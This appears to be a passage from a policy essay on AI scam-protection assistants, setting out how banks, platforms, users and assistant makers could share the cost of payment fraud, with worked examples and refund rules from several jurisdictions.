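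### What a personal agent cannot see

The best argument for leaving protection to banks and platforms is that they see millions of accounts, whereas a personal agent sees only one person's affairs. The account in the Missouri property case held money from several victims. An assistant working for any one of them would have seen a single payment to an unfamiliar account, but the bank could see all the transfers.

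Suppose that one large first payment in 2,000 is fraudulent. The bank notices that twenty strangers have paid the same new account within a week, a pattern 1,000 times as common among fraudulent payments as among honest ones. This raises the chance of fraud to about 33 per cent. The user's assistant detects that the payment follows a month of messages from someone the user has never met, a pattern 100 times as common among fraudulent payments. On its own, this raises the chance to only about 5 per cent. If the two clues are independent, together they raise it to 98 per cent.

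In this example the bank's clue is stronger, but neither clue alone would justify stopping a payment against the customer's wishes. The assistant could ask the bank whether other customers had reported an account, without revealing its user's conversations. The bank could ask only whether the assistant had concerns. Either side might refuse, because banks worry about revealing how they detect fraud and users may not want an assistant that talks to their bank.

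Platforms also have a practical advantage, because they can turn protection on for millions of people who would never look for an assistant. For most scams, even an imperfectly loyal assistant is better than none. There may be many exceptions, however, if a platform's assistant ignores scams that involve the platform itself. In May 2025, Meta's safety staff estimated that its platforms were involved in a third of all successful scams in the United States.

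### Who could pay

How the assistant is funded affects both who gets it and whose interests it serves.

| Who pays | Reason to serve the user | Who would probably have it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, by subscription | Strong if the maker has no other income | Mainly cautious or better-off people | Buyers can't easily check its loyalty |
| Banks | Depends on their share of the losses | Customers of participating banks | Sees little outside the bank |
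| Government | Can count benefits to everyone | Potentially everyone | People may not trust it with their messages |
| Phone makers, on the device | Mixed, especially if they sell advertising | Owners of recent phones | Small models make more mistakes |

A subscription fits the idea of loyalty best, and Greenwood suggests that makers could charge more for a version that carries legal duties. The assistant in the earlier illustration would have to prevent 61 per cent of the average loss to justify a fee of $5 a month plus $12.60 worth of time spent on false warnings. People who could afford the subscription might still decline it, as many car owners in Mexico did when their free year of LoJack ended.

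A bank could give the assistant to every customer. If the assistant costs $30 a year and halves an average loss of $118, it prevents $59 of losses per customer, so the bank covers its costs if it would otherwise bear at least 51 per cent of those losses. The bank's share depends largely on the reimbursement rules. Anderson warns that companies often design security mechanisms to shift liability, and a bank's assistant could do this too, by issuing warnings mainly so that the bank can later refuse to refund customers who ignored them.

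A government could justify spending more, because it would count benefits to people without an assistant. At $30 each, covering all 265 million American adults would cost about $8 billion a year, roughly half of the $15.7 billion in losses it would prevent under the same assumptions. Covering only the roughly 60 million people over 65 would cost $1.8 billion. But many people would object to a government program reading their messages. Paying independent groups to develop an open model, which anyone could inspect and run, would cost less and partly address that objection.

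Running the assistant on the user's phone removes most of the cost per message, but the small models that fit there give too many false alerts for daily use. The phone maker also controls the updates and may be an advertising company. In the compromise described earlier, the phone sends only suspicious conversations to a larger model. The user's subscription would cover only those conversations, and banks could fund a shared list of payees for the phone to check.

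## Who should bear the cost of fraud and of preventing it

Whether a bank gains from giving its customers an assistant depends on how much of their losses it has to refund. Refund rules also affect how carefully platforms check their advertisers and how carefully people check strangers.

### The party that can prevent a loss most cheaply

Under one theory of liability, a loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed the idea in his work on accidents. A party that has to pay for losses will spend money to prevent them as long as prevention is cheaper, and no regulator has to tell it how. Liability under this theory doesn't depend on blame, so a bank that did nothing wrong may still be the best party to pay if it could have stopped a fraudulent payment for less than anyone else.

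The principle is hard to apply to fraud because several parties can each prevent part of the same loss. An investment scam may start with an advertisement on a social network and end with a transfer between two banks. If only one of these companies has to pay, the others have little reason to act.

In an invented example, scams cost the average person £100 a year, and three precautions are possible. Checking advertisers costs the platform £12 per person and prevents 40 per cent of the losses. Holding suspicious payments costs the bank £12 per person and prevents 50 per cent. Checking strangers' claims takes £5 worth of the user's time and prevents 30 per cent. Each precaution prevents that share of whatever losses the others leave. All three together cost £29 and leave £21 in losses, for a total of £50, which is lower than for any other combination.

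The table shows what happens if each party takes its precaution only when doing so saves it money.

| Who bears the losses | Precautions taken | Remaining losses | Losses plus precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User's | £70 | £75 |
| Bank | Bank's | £50 | £62 |
| Bank and platform, half each | Bank's | £50 | £62 |
| User, unless the bank or platform skipped its precaution | All three | £21 | £50 |
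| Bank, unless the platform or user skipped its precaution | All three | £21 | £50 |

Making the user bear all the losses gives the worst result, even though the user's precaution costs the least per pound of loss prevented. If one party has to bear all the losses, it should be the bank. Splitting them equally between the bank and the platform does no better here, because the platform still wouldn't check advertisers. Once the bank has acted, those checks would prevent another £20 of losses, but the platform would save only £10 and the checks would cost it £12. A bank that bore all the losses could offer to pay for the checks, but the checks would also protect other banks' customers, so each bank would rather let another one pay.

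In the last two rows, scammers take the same £21. Victims bear that loss under one rule and the bank refunds it under the other, so a rule can move a loss without reducing it. Moving it can still be worthwhile, because losing a retirement fund harms one person more than losing the same sum harms a bank with millions of customers. Under both rules, someone must decide what each party should have done and check whether it did. Firms may then do only what the rule lists.

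### How five jurisdictions divide the losses

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| | Status | Who bears authorised fraud losses | Can platforms have to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | In force since October 2024 | The sending and receiving banks, half each, within limits | No |
| Singapore | In force since December 2024 | Usually the victim, as the framework covers only unauthorised payments | No, but phone companies can |
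| Australia | Main duties start in March 2027 | A firm that failed in its duties, otherwise the victim | Yes |
| European Union | Not yet law | The bank, if the scammer posed as the bank; otherwise often the victim | Yes, to banks that have refunded victims |
| United States | Existing law | Usually the victim | Courts are still deciding |

Britain goes furthest in refunding victims. Frontier Economics' *Independent evaluation of APP scam policies* (2026), which the country's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned, describes the scheme, which covers authorised push payment (APP) scams. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim, and may deduct up to £100. It can refuse to refund a customer who did not take enough care, unless that customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam harder to resist.

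The scheme excludes international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a person's own accounts. It therefore does not cover many of the largest losses, because victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud usually pay through an exchange.

Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework is close to the fourth row of the example. Fintech News Singapore describes it as a "waterfall". The bank pays if it failed in any of its duties. If it met them all, the phone company pays if it failed in any of its own. If neither failed, the victim bears the loss. The law firm Allen & Gledhill (2024) lists banks, some payment companies and mobile networks as the firms with duties. But the regulators, including IMDA (2023), limited the framework to unauthorised payments resulting from phishing when they consulted on it. Someone who sends money to a fake investment fund gets nothing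 under it, even if the bank was careless.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework covers platforms as well as banks and phone companies. The Australian Treasury (2026) announced in May that the government had designated all three sectors, with duties starting on 31 March 2027. Firms had to join an outside dispute-resolution scheme by 1 September 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). *Australia's world-leading scams prevention framework is nearing implementation*, from Financier Worldwide, explains that firms must take "reasonable steps" against scams, which are set out in a separate code for each sector.

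A company that breaks the rules can be penalised up to A$50 million, and victims can sue for damages, according to another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin (2026). A large fine can make a company more careful without refunding anybody, so Australia could reduce losses while shifting few of them from victims to companies. Under a further proposal, victims with verified losses below A$3,000 would get their money back without a full investigation. That would spare them a dispute over which of three companies failed, though it might attract false claims. ABA (2026), the banks' association, wants the framework to put prevention first and to keep encouraging customers to take sensible precautions.

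The European Union has nearly finished a new Payment Services Regulation. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) reports that the member governments adopted their position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. In early November, the European Parliament still had to hold its final vote before the text could be signed and published. The rules will apply 18 to 21 months after that, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue*, so mid-2028 at the earliest.

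The compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) gives consumers a full refund if a scammer posed as their bank and misused its phone number, website or other channels. They must report the fraud to the bank and the police, and they lose the refund if they were grossly negligent. The text rejects refunding every deceived customer, because of the cost and moral hazard (the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss). Member states may give victims more generous rights.

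According to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will have to compensate banks that have refunded victims. Very large platforms must also ask advertisers of financial services to prove they are authorised. BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, welcomes both changes in *More protection when making payments*.

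The compensation rule may matter less than it seems. Platforms owe compensation only after a bank has refunded a victim, but the automatic refund covers losses to scammers who pose as the bank, and most investment scam advertisements don't involve posing as a bank. A platform could leave up an advertisement for a fake fund and owe nothing, unless the bank had to refund the victims for another reason. The rule also gives platforms a reason to respond to reports but not to look for scams themselves. Users' assistants could help by reporting scam advertisements, because a platform can't say it didn't know about an advertisement after receiving a report.

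In the United States, banks must refund unauthorised electronic transfers, but no general rule requires them to refund customers who were deceived into paying. Zelle's three largest owner banks refunded scam victims only 12 per cent of the time in 2023. Satyam and colleagues report that the same banks' refund rate for unauthorised fraud fell from 62 per cent in 2019 to 38 per cent in 2023. A legal right to a refund is evidently worth less when the bank also decides whether a payment was unauthorised. However, the figures don't show how many of the refused claims were false, or how many concerned payments that customers had approved.

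### What happened in Britain

British victims now get more of their money back, but how much more depends on which losses are counted. Frontier Economics puts refunds at 65 per cent of all British authorised fraud losses, up from 54 per cent before the refund scheme. The PSR (2026) reports 88 per cent, or £316 million, for the 18 months to March 2026, but that rate includes only claims the scheme covers, which were 301,500 of the 438,300 made. Some of the excluded claims were ordinary disputes with traders, but others came from people who had lost money to scammers.

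Victims' chances of a refund still depend on their bank. The share of losses refunded ranged from 21 to 94 per cent across firms, although differences in record-keeping account for some of the gap. One firm refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others never used that reason. Firms also differed in how often they identified a customer as vulnerable, from 2 to 38 per cent of claims.

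Scammers also took less through Faster Payments, the main system for instant transfers. Losses were about 21 per cent lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. This may be consistent with UK Finance's report that some kinds of authorised fraud rose sharply in 2025, because UK Finance counts a case when the bank closes it and Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Investment scams take up to 18 months on average to come to light, so many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the scheme did.

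The same delay limits the evaluation. To make a fair comparison, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims had reported within six months. Its result therefore provides little evidence about long investment scams, which an assistant would most need to stop.

The rule applied to every bank at once, so there is no comparison group. The best evidence that it caused the fall is that fraud fell most where banks' incentives changed most. Before the scheme, banks that received stolen money generally paid nothing towards refunds. Under the scheme, the five that had received the most fraud for their size cut it by 52 to 94 per cent, while the five that had received the least cut it by at most 23 per cent. Some of the worst performers might have improved anyway, since unusually bad results tend to be followed by better ones. But one firm told the evaluators that the refund rule was "the main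 driver behind the investment" in new controls.

Some of the fraud may have moved. Losses to authorised scams using international payments, which the scheme excludes, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics' figures show how much this could matter:

| | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in losses from scams reported within six months | +73 |
| Banks' extra costs for prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
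| Net benefit | +17 to +29 |
| Fall in scams reported later, if it followed the same pattern | +18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the scheme caused all of it | −39 |
| Net benefit after both adjustments | −4 to +8 |

Frontier Economics still thinks the scheme was worthwhile, because online payments and AI would probably have increased fraud without it. That is plausible, but nobody knows how large the increase would have been. The table also leaves out the cost of delays to honest customers, which the regulator had forecast at £6 million to £25 million a year. Deducting that would change the last line to between −£29 million and £2 million. On this evidence, the scheme has roughly paid for itself, not counting the distress it spared people who would otherwise have become victims.

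The evaluation also makes it possible to separate the losses shifted to banks from the losses prevented. Consumers gained £73 million a year: £39 million from higher refund rates and £34 million from prevented scams. Banks paid for the higher refund rates, but they also saved about £39 million in refunds on the prevented scams, so their total refunds hardly changed. Scammers lost the £73 million that consumers gained. If fraud had not fallen, the higher refund rate would have moved money from banks to victims without reducing scammers' income.

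Banks now question or hold up more payments, especially cryptocurrency purchases, international transfers and payments by people who seem vulnerable. Frontier Economics found no clear sign that this had made people use Faster Payments less. But it did not count how many honest payments banks delayed or refused, so it is unclear how much inconvenience customers faced for each scam stopped.

So far, there is little sign that refunds have made people careless. Banks refused about 3 per cent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and that share has fallen recently. Confirmed false claims made up 0.5 per cent by value. But banks told the evaluators that carelessness is hard to prove, so it could increase without affecting these figures. Refunds also cannot make people less careful if they do not know about them, and only 24 per cent of consumers knew about the scheme in January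 2025. The effect will be easier to judge once most people know they are covered.

The scheme still puts the whole cost on banks. In its response to the evaluation, the PSR called on technology and phone companies to help, and it plans to publish figures at the end of 2026 on which platforms scammers use. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a formal consultation for December on changes to the scheme.

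### Is a payment by a deceived agent authorised?

All these rules assume that a person approves each payment. A user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month hasn't specifically approved any single purchase, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. Yet under current EU law, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it, according to another law firm, Ashurst.

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a watch for up to £300. The agent might buy it from a fake shop, send £300 to a stranger because of text planted on a web page, or misread the request and spend £500. Freshfields (2026) noted in May that regulators had given no guidance on who pays when an agent exceeds its limit or a fraudulent payment goes through it.

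One argument for treating all three payments as authorised is that the user chose the agent, benefits from its convenience and could have set tighter limits, while the bank sees only a valid instruction from the customer's own software. Another is that if banks had to refund every bad purchase an agent made, users would have less reason to choose a careful agent, and makers would have less reason to improve theirs.

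But the user never agreed to pay a stranger or to spend £500. Planted text also resembles theft more than persuasion, because the scammer gives the instruction and the user may know nothing about it. Under the EU's new rules, a payment that a fraudster initiates or changes counts as unauthorised, and a record of a successful security check does not by itself prove that the customer consented. A user robbed through an agent should arguably be no worse off than one whose card was stolen.

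The fake shop is harder to classify. It looks most like ordinary authorised fraud, because the agent did what the user asked, as a person might have done. But Britain's refund scheme is for consumers whom a scammer deceived into authorising a payment, so it might not apply when the scammer deceived only the software. Freshfields suggests that regulators might apply the authorised fraud rules by analogy, which would close this gap for payments the scheme otherwise covers. In the United States, treating the purchase as authorised fraud would usually leave the user with the loss.

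The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators could split authorisation into stages, starting with the user's permission for the agent to act within certain limits. A payment outside those limits could count as unauthorised, while one within them could qualify for a refund if a scammer had deceived the user or the agent. This would give people a reason to set sensible limits, which the spending controls described earlier could record. Osborne Clarke, another law firm, expects disputes to depend on whether the user approved the payee, the amount and the timing, and whether anyone can prove it.

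Clear limits would not help if a scammer persuaded the user to raise them. For ordinary bank transfers, the EU text requires that, by default, an increase in the limit requested remotely by a customer takes effect only after four hours. This is similar to the delay suggested earlier for changes to an assistant's payment rules, and it would also suit increases to an agent's budget.

Any rule also has to be fair to honest sellers. Linklaters' *Agentic payments* asks what right users have to undo a purchase their agent made, and how undoing it would affect merchants. If an agent misreads a request and orders the wrong watch from a real shop, making the shop fund the refund would mean it pays for a mistake it didn't make.

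### Does ignoring the assistant count as negligence?

A bank might want to refuse a refund to a customer whose own assistant had warned against the payment. British consumers must already pay attention to relevant warnings. In the EU text, ignoring a specific warning from the bank is one factor in deciding whether a customer was grossly negligent. The list of factors doesn't mention warnings from the customer's own software, but it is not exhaustive.

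The argument for counting an assistant's warnings is that the assistant may have more information than the bank. If it told the user that a trading platform had no licence and correctly predicted the scammer's next request, the user was better informed than any standard bank message would have made them. Refunding people who ignore such warnings would also give users less reason to read them.

Most of an assistant's warnings may be wrong. Suppose it queries payments of £1,000 and is right one time in 50. Ignoring a warning then costs £20 on average, so it makes sense to spend ten minutes, worth perhaps £3, phoning the payee. But if a genuine purchase is worth £50 more to the user than its price, cancelling every queried payment would lose the user an average of £49 each time to save £20. A fair test would therefore be whether the user took a quick step to check, not whether they obeyed the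 warning.

Scammers also prepare their victims for warnings, for instance by telling them that banks dislike cryptocurrency. Someone who ignores a warning for that reason is still being deceived. The EU text partly allows for this by also considering how complex the scam was and whether the customer was known to be especially vulnerable.

A more practical objection is that users could lose refunds because they had an assistant. If banks could demand its records, a person who had received a warning would have a weaker claim than a neighbour who had no assistant. Some people would turn their assistant off or choose one that rarely warned them. The law could avoid this by letting users keep the records private, but a bank would then find it harder to expose a false claim. A compromise would be to count only warnings that the assistant had shared with the bank before the payment, with the user's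 permission.

A rule could also treat people as negligent for not having an assistant. If an assistant cost little and prevented many losses, the least-cost-avoider principle would favour this rule, and more people would install one. But no one has measured how much money these assistants save their users. People would also have to let software read their private messages to keep their right to a refund. The rule would most harm those who can't afford or manage an assistant, many of whom are among the people most at risk.

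The legal standards make such a finding unlikely for now. The EU text requires a "significant degree of carelessness", such as keeping a card and its security code together. Not using a new kind of software falls far short of that standard.

Rewarding people who have an assistant would be fairer than penalising those who don't, but a small reward would achieve little. If British banks stopped deducting £100 from refunds to customers with an approved assistant, the offer would be worth at most 37p a year to the average adult, because banks accept about 200,000 claims a year, roughly one for every 270 adults. Giving people the assistant free would be a much stronger incentive.

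### Should the assistant's maker pay?

The maker is often the least-cost avoider for flaws in its own software, because it can correct a mistake for every user at once. Making it liable would also reduce the conflict of interest described in the last section. In that section's example, each false alarm cost the maker $1, and the maker would accept only 100 false alarms to prevent a $20,000 loss, while the user would accept 4,000.

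If the maker had to pay a fifth of every loss its assistant missed, it would accept 4,100 false alarms for each loss prevented, close to what the user wants. If it had to pay the whole loss, it would accept 20,100, and an assistant that now warns too rarely would warn about almost everything, far more often than the user wants.

Requiring makers to refund the losses their assistants fail to prevent would also make protection more expensive. The assistant in an earlier illustration cost $30 a year and halved an average loss of $118. A maker that had to refund the remaining $59 would need to charge at least $89. Users would be no worse off on average, because the extra $59 would cover losses they would otherwise bear themselves, and many would welcome the insurance. But people who expected to need a refund would be the most likely to sign up, which would raise the price further. Volunteers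 who maintain a free assistant could not offer such a guarantee. A company that stopped half of all scams would still owe refunds for the rest, which it could avoid by offering no protection.

The case for liability is stronger when the assistant makes the payment itself, because the loss then comes from something it did rather than something it failed to notice. Ashurst asks whether the provider of such an agent would need a licence as a payment initiation service, a business that starts payments from a customer's bank account. If so, EU rules would partly settle who is liable. Under the new text, such a service may not change the amount or the payee, and it is responsible for the part of the transaction it controls. The customer can claim from the bank first, and the bank and the service then settle who pays. This would suit users of AI agents, who can't be expected to work out whether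 the bank, the agent or the model behind it had failed.

Licensing would also have a drawback, because large companies could get a licence easily but the independent makers that Kapoor and colleagues hope for might not. An assistant that can only advise or delay would need less regulation, so some makers might leave users to make payments themselves. That would remove much of the danger, but also some of the convenience.

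A narrower rule would make the maker pay only if it knew about a flaw and neither fixed it nor switched off the affected feature. This resembles the EU's rule for platforms and would let small makers offer imperfect protection. It also shares that rule's weakness, because a company that avoids looking for flaws is liable for fewer of them. To correct this, the law could also make the maker liable for flaws that reasonable testing would have found. In Guardio's experiment, a program needed less than four minutes to find a fake login page that an AI browser would accept, so a maker that had never run such a test could hardly call the flaw unforeseeable.
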